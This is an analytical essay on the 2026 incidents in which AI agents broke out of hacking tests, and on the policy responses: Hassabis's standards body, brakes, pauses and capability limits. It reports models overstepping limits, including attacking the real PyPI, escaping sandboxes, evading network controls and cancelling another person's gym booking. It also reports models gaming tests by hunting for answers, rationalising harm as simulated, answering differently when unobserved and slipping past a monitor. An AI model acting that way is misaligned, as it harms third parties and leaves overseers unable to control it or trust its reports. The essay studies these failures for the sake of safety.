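In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing its surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

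Mythos 5 worried the company most. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognized evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. In 72% of cases it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not raise the question. At one point it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

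The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, since more doubt about the simulation should then have led to fewer attacks. When the researchers instead stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

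Reminding the model of the rules had an effect, but the effect soon wore off. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to deal only with the systems named in its task, and varied how recently the model had received it.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the original run. If three turns of the model's own work can more than halve an instruction's effect, a rule at the top of the prompt may do little hundreds of actions later.

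Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that a model had tried to conceal what it did, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond its task. One result complicates this slightly. When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect and warns that small changes in wording can change the answer. Still, a model can mislead people without hiding anything. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, on the transcript. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated.

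The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth looked somewhat better. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was on a full replica, but it stopped when it found out that the internet was real. It may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most replays.

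Newer models also did better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the figures may not apply to the real internet.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its second account was harsher than its first, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

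### Meta, Google and tens of thousands of smaller incidents

Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. An error by Meta's testing partner gave a model internet access during a hacking test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and the model broke into another company. Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had done. The incident became public on 5 August, when a Meta spokesperson confirmed it.

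A day earlier, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported a case with a different set-up. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfigured network can't explain the series of unauthorised actions the model then took online.

In September, three weeks after the ChessBase post, it emerged that Google's Gemini, the model that Hassabis's own laboratory develops, had hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments, so the problem was not limited to his competitors.

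In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps include getting around guardrails, escaping sandboxes, setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitors. The count includes failed attempts, and some incidents come from tests in which the companies deliberately provoke their models to misbehave. Most have caused no known real-world harm.

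The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it came from. Mills's sources say companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escaping was the only way to solve them. That rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary work.

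A few of the incidents affected the public. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still called the Hugging Face incident the most severe the company had seen. Some OpenAI staff regard it as a one-off because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model.

### Do AI agents go rogue?

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to calling these agents rogue. "AI agents don't go rogue," he writes in an essay for The Conversation, republished by Mapping Ignorance as *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). "That's something only humans do." He argues that the word suggests software has a will of its own and wrongly implies that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little about it. Computer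 scientists have understood for decades that software will pursue every available route to its objective unless people specify its limits. Desai names this problem after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which an AI plays a game that threatens to start a real nuclear war. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a similar complaint, calling the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues.

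The companies' own reports give Desai a good deal of support. Anthropic told its models to attack, did not tell them which systems were off limits, wrongly told them they were offline and switched off the safeguards. It says that a prompt explaining the limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet entirely, and that properly isolated machines would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI set its agents many tasks that no model had ever solved, had already rewarded similar cheating in training, and let a run continue after an alarm had led its staff to the message board. Stories about rogue bots draw attention to the software rather than to the people who made these decisions. They also make the remedy sound more mysterious than it is, since checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is ordinary engineering.

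Hassabis could accept nearly all of this. He wants people to specify goals "clearly enough", so his warning covers an agent that pursues a badly specified goal by doing something nobody had prohibited. He doesn't excuse the companies either, since he says building the guardrails is the frontier labs' job. Much of the disagreement is therefore about blame and the word "rogue". Desai has the stronger argument about the word, because Hassabis could say only "off the rails" without weakening his warning.

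The rest of the disagreement is about a factual question, whether better specification would be enough. It would certainly help, since Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked authorisation. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

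But several of the summer's findings suggest that it would not be enough. Mythos 5 stated in its reasoning that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, but it did not apply that rule because it had concluded that this was not the real PyPI. Explicit reminders became much less effective within three turns. Desai's remedy includes controlling what agents can do as well as what they are told, and OpenAI had tried to impose such controls. Its network controls refused an agent's connection, but the agent found a way around them that the engineers did not know existed.

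*AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an agent that was booking places at a gym and found that the software did not enforce the restrictions it displayed. When its user asked to move up a waiting list, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have stopped it, but somebody would have had to think of that rule first. CSIRO argues that people cannot predict every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent understands when it applies. Better specification and sounder engineering would probably have prevented most of the break-ins of 2026, but they would not have met Hassabis's standard of "no way" around the guardrails.

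### Was his forecast wrong?

Hassabis said that the danger was "not today's systems". If he meant that the AI of early 2026 did not break out of its limits, he was wrong, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems in January. He could not have known this, since even Anthropic did not find out until August. If he meant that such systems were still too weak to cause very serious harm, the summer's events are consistent with what he said. The known damage is mainly stolen credentials, copied code and data, some deleted records, and the work of cleaning up.

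Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within the exercise's limits and that contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added tests of this kind, but thinks that other gaps probably remain.

Such gaps matter more as models become more capable, and Hassabis expects models to improve a great deal by 2030. If the harm is small because models are weak, that protection will disappear as they improve, and the tests may not show when this happens.

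The damage stayed small partly because of the agents' limited ability, but also because of their goals and the defenders' quick response. The agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and used it to look for test answers. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done much more damage with the same access. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. The harm in these cases is a poor measure of how much the same agents could have done with a different goal.

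It is equally hard to estimate from these cases how often agents will break their limits in normal use. Nearly all the serious incidents happened in hacking tests, where companies had told the models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. OpenAI's records from May are some reason to doubt this, because the agents that first probed Artifactory and left notes for one another were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file.

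## Autumn 2026: what Hassabis and others want done

On 14 October 2026, Hassabis told Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin that the summer's break-ins were "early warning shots". According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026), he said that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". He said they could become major next year or in "the next couple years" unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026) reports the timeframe as one or two years.

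| When he spoke | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Agents capable enough to go seriously off the rails | 2028 to 2030 |
| 14 July 2026 | Open models with today's hacking abilities, and perhaps biological and nuclear ones | By January 2028 |
| 14 October 2026 | Major incidents involving agents, unless people do more about security | 2027 or 2028 |

His forecast dates have moved forward by a year or two since the interview in the video. But the three forecasts are about different things, and the last is conditional, so the shift is weaker evidence that he has changed his mind than it seems.

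His explanation for the limited damage leaves out the agents' goals. The agents at Hugging Face were only trying to get test answers, so equally powerful agents with different goals may be able to cause a major incident.

Three months earlier, on 14 July, Hassabis had called AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face had ended the day before, and the public did not learn of it for another two days. His October warning was thus about what new models had already done, rather than what they could do, as in July.

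### A standards body for the most powerful models

In a talk at Stanford, apparently given in May and published by McDowell (2026) on 18 June, Hassabis said the leading labs were in a prisoners' dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do. A company that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that "defects" by releasing early. He called the result a "race to the bottom" and said that changing it was urgent.

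Hassabis wanted "some form of government involvement" but thought ordinary regulation was too slow, because two-year-old AI was already "ancient history". He thought the rules would have to change quickly, and that the leading labs should help inform them because they see problems first. He admitted that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of the checks needed. He didn't yet say which government should act or what it should require, but he promised to present some ideas later in the year.

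On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for "urgent action" on the risks that might arise as AGI approaches. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

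The new body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that exceeded them would count as "frontier-class". At first, labs would voluntarily submit such models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests proved reliable, such a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt.

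The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. It would also test whether agents tried to get around their guardrails or showed signs of deception. At first, it would update the tests perhaps every quarter, consulting the AI labs. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that the labs could not train their models to pass. The industry would provide most of the money, but Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

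If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. This part of the plan bears most directly on the race he regrets, but he says the least about it. He doesn't specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need, or whether labs would have to slow their training or only their releases. He also doesn't say what score a model would need to pass the tests.

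The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the plan. Several of the models behind the break-ins were unreleased or still in development, so a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late. Hassabis says the body should encourage strong internal cybersecurity, but he lists this as good practice, not as something a lab must prove.

The rules Hassabis wants would also be hard to enforce on models that anyone can download. He would apply them to these models and to foreign ones, but the United States can only bar a model from its own market, and it can't recall copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded. He told Axios that dangerous abilities could reach downloadable models within 18 months, so his plan is weak against the danger he dates most precisely.

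In Dublin he added that the world would eventually need an international body, with a certification process that is "proportionate with the risks" and can change quickly. He also wanted AI developers to borrow ideas from biology and the nuclear sector. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) comes from this proposal. The News International's reports of the speech do not mention any specific practices he would borrow.

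Some nuclear habits would have helped that summer. Nuclear engineers put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public so that one failure can't cause a disaster. At OpenAI, a single package server gave agents both a message board and a way out. Nuclear operators also report and study near misses, whereas OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm had led them to that message board. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI's agents searched their containment for flaws, which a reactor doesn't do.

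### From his proposal to the labs' own plan

Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the Trump administration had been "very positive" and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The timing seemed good because in June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted binding rules, but he wanted them to come from a government agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the agency that oversees American aviation.

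In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise five problems with the proposal, according to a Chinese summary of the article. If the industry pays for the body, its standards may end up suiting the industry. Unlike checks on stockbrokers, tests of frontier models will uncover secrets valuable to foreign intelligence services. Other countries may not trust an American body. The body may also lack a legal right to see the models and enough skilled public staff. The science of testing is also immature.

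They don't consider these problems a reason to wait. They suggest separating standard-setting from testing, and involving allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. They also want supervision throughout a model's development instead of a one-time certificate, which would help close the gap before release.

In September the labs took up the idea. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Hassabis wrote that the details of Amodei's idea needed refining but the "direction is correct"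 (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Three days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would serve.

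Gomez's complaint became harder to dismiss later that month. On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies had not said how it would enforce those standards.

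This differs from what Hassabis proposed. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. An organization that labs can leave at will is funded by its industry, as FINRA is, but lacks FINRA's power to make its members obey.

### What Google has committed itself to

Google already has its own rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April and centres on critical capability levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Three groups of levels concern misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, and for large-scale manipulation. Another group concerns AI that can do AI research, because this could reduce society's ability to manage all the other risks.

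The April version added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant harm. One covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. This level is the part of the Framework closest to Hassabis's worry about AI going rogue.

Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. It also tests later versions if they have meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release. For critical levels, Google sets somewhat lower "alert thresholds" to give itself time to prepare. Google's next steps depend on the level and on what it wants to do with the model.

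| Level reached | To release the model | To use it inside Google | To continue developing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No extra measures | No extra measures | No extra measures |
| Misuse | Safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable, plus security | Security | Security |
| Critical level for AI research | Safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable, plus security | The same, if the use is high-risk | Security |
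| Tracked level for AI research and misalignment | Safeguards as above, or a finding that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, plus security | The same, if the use is high-risk | Security |

"Security" here means protecting the model's parameters from theft and tampering. For critical levels, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tracked level for misalignment doesn't require one.

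The last column matters most for the race. Google can keep training a model that reaches a level, as long as the parameters are secure enough. Most of the obligations begin when Google deploys a model, so they probably would not have applied to hacking tests like those in which Gemini broke into three companies.

When it judges whether the risk of a release is acceptable, Google also allows itself to consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. It may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. One reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful could lower the standard for all of them, which is the race to the bottom that Hassabis described at Stanford.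 Google writes that its precautions will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations take similar ones.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the latest version an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin. Google still relies on its own judgement and has limited accountability to anyone else.

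On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model reached developers about two weeks later. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers tests by outside organisations and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly in them. Google thus accepted a short delay for safety, though an ordinary staged launch could involve a delay of the same length.

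### Brakes and laws

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who also spoke in Dublin, called 2026 a "sobering year" and wanted governments to pass safety laws quickly. "No company or technology should be above the law," he said, according to The News International, and he told his own industry to get over its aversion to regulation. He also wanted "safety brakes" that let people shut down an AI system, or at least slow it, especially when it controls critical infrastructure.

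A brake has an advantage over everything Hassabis asks for because it works whether an agent has a badly written goal, has learned the wrong one or has misread its surroundings, and nobody needs to know which. It also doesn't depend on the immature science of testing, since people can run a drill to check whether a machine stops when told to.

However, somebody has to decide to use a brake, and OpenAI noticed signs of the Hugging Face break-in only after it was over. The brake must also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that plans ahead may have a reason to disable it. Smith's brakes would therefore need good monitoring and secure barriers, which leaves much of the problem Hassabis describes unsolved.

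The laws Smith wants would bind companies that don't want to join a voluntary scheme, and the European Union already has some means of applying pressure. The European Commission has asked the largest AI companies for safety reports (Zeballos Báez, *Señales de alerta*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that hacking by so-called rogue AI undermines trust in the technology (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). Smith wants the law now, while Hassabis, who is not against legal requirements, wants the tests shown to work first.

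### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed limits

OpenAI paused some of its training, a step that Hassabis's plan reserves for a crisis. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause, on 23 September, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

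OpenAI describes the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in their own containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These measures apply before release, which is when the summer's agents escaped. Google's Framework and Hassabis's 30-day review both cover that period poorly. However, OpenAI adopted its measures voluntarily and could withdraw them.

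On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only when a lab has shown that its safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such limits are attractive because they would apply to a model while it was still in the laboratory. They would also remove much of the reward for racing, since a lab that reached the limit early would have to wait.

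The labs would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Any lab can calculate perplexity on an agreed text with little compute, and it doesn't depend on exam questions that models soon master.

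Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

That last point is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab at the limit could keep building stronger agents. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, this kind of training was also associated with more specification gaming. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore encourage the behaviour it was supposed to guard against. But Kaplan's argument is against the measure, and an agreed limit could use a better one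 or combine several.

### Stopping altogether

Some critics think this is not enough. Two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that people might be running out of time to prevent it. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

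The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Hassabis has signed a statement about the risk of extinction and has said that nobody knows how to contain an AGI. In most industries, a company whose leader said this about its next product would have to solve the problem before building it.

A court order would also bind all five defendants at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. It would not apply to a laboratory in China, and it would delay the medicines and other benefits Hassabis expects. Its effect on safety research is less clear. Researchers can study existing models for years, but some failures may appear only in more capable ones. Supporters of a halt can answer that this is a reason not to build such models until people can contain them.

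### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "irresponsible" at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September and said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

Huang has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells chips to the labs and would sell fewer if they slowed down. But there is a good case for his view. No AI has yet taken lasting control of anything important from its owners. Nearly all of the summer's serious incidents happened in hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and DeepMind's researchers had seen no case of deceptive alignment as of April 2025. Predicting human extinction requires extrapolating a long way from this evidence.

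The argument is much weaker against what Hassabis said in Dublin. He forecast major incidents, and an agent could cause one without threatening humanity, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers and deleting records. AI agents have already broken into companies and deleted records. Hassabis also concedes a good deal to the sceptics, writing in July that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen. He thinks this uncertainty calls for caution because the stakes are so high, while Huang thinks people should have better evidence before they make alarming predictions.

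Others suspect the labs' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asks whether the companies want a pause for safety or a strategic retreat. Techdirt, objecting to the word "rogue", made the related complaint that dramatic language distracts people from more important issues. Hassabis's proposal partly avoids this objection because his standards body would also check whether labs watermark AI-generated images, and watermarking is his main technical remedy for deepfakes. Reporting incidents would also help with present harms, while a ban on new frontier models would do less for someone already harmed by an existing chatbot.

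### Can one company slow down by itself?

Much of the disagreement is about whether the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma. The invented numbers below show what Lab A gains, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Lab A hurries | 8 | 3 |

Lab A gains more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 3 points each, when they could have had 6 each by not hurrying. A regulator can fix this by taking more than 2 points from any lab that hurries. If it catches only half of the labs that hurry, the penalty has to be more than 4 points.

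Now suppose that if either lab hurries, there is a 30% chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 10 points. This lowers each lab's expected score by 3 points in every case except the one where both are careful.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 6 | −1 |
| Lab A hurries | 5 | 0 |

Lab A should now hurry only if it expects its rival to hurry, and otherwise be careful. The labs no longer need a penalty, but they need good reason to trust each other. Leaders who believe their own warnings should see the race this way, which would explain why four competitors could endorse a slowdown within nine hours. It also suggests that the endorsement would matter if inspectors could see whether a rival is still training.

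OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can stop alone for a week or two, but not that it could do so for a year. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the industry was divided outside the four biggest labs. La Nación's *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes* lists competition, a reluctant American government and geopolitics as the obstacles. If a Chinese lab thinks a disaster is unlikely, it is still playing the first game, and trust among American companies will not change its choice.

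### Would voluntary standards last?

Under Hassabis's plan, testing would be voluntary at first, and passing the tests would later become compulsory. This order could help avoid a law based on bad tests, which could keep safe models off the market and let dangerous ones through, and would be hard to repeal. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg, among others, have criticised leaving the industry to police itself.

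They worry that the first stage may be the only one. Hassabis wanted federal oversight from the beginning, and within ten weeks of his essay the labs were planning to do without it. Google has also dropped a difficult promise before, when it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Its Framework allows it to consider what competitors do, and it expects to change the Framework substantially as it learns more. This doesn't mean that the labs are insincere, but a voluntary rule is easy to follow when it requires only a two-week delay, and nobody has yet seen what the labs will do when following one would mean giving up the lead.

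### Is there enough time?

Hassabis wrote in July, much as he had said at Davos, that people can solve the technical problem, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space". He adds that they are not doing so now. If the new body starts work in early 2027 and updates its tests every quarter, it will have completed about eight rounds of updates by the end of 2028, when the period he named in Dublin ends. At Stanford he said he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, which would allow between eight and twenty rounds.

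Whether that is enough depends on how fast the tests improve. Anthropic's tests missed the recklessness of Mythos 5, which the company discovered only after OpenAI's announcement. People who want a halt can reasonably say that a field that learns of its failures this way isn't ready for much more capable systems. Huang would say that nobody has shown such systems to be dangerous. Hassabis's position is between these two, and it requires somebody to have the power to slow the labs down if the tests fall behind. His July plan would have given that power to the standards body, but the labs have not said whether theirs will have it.
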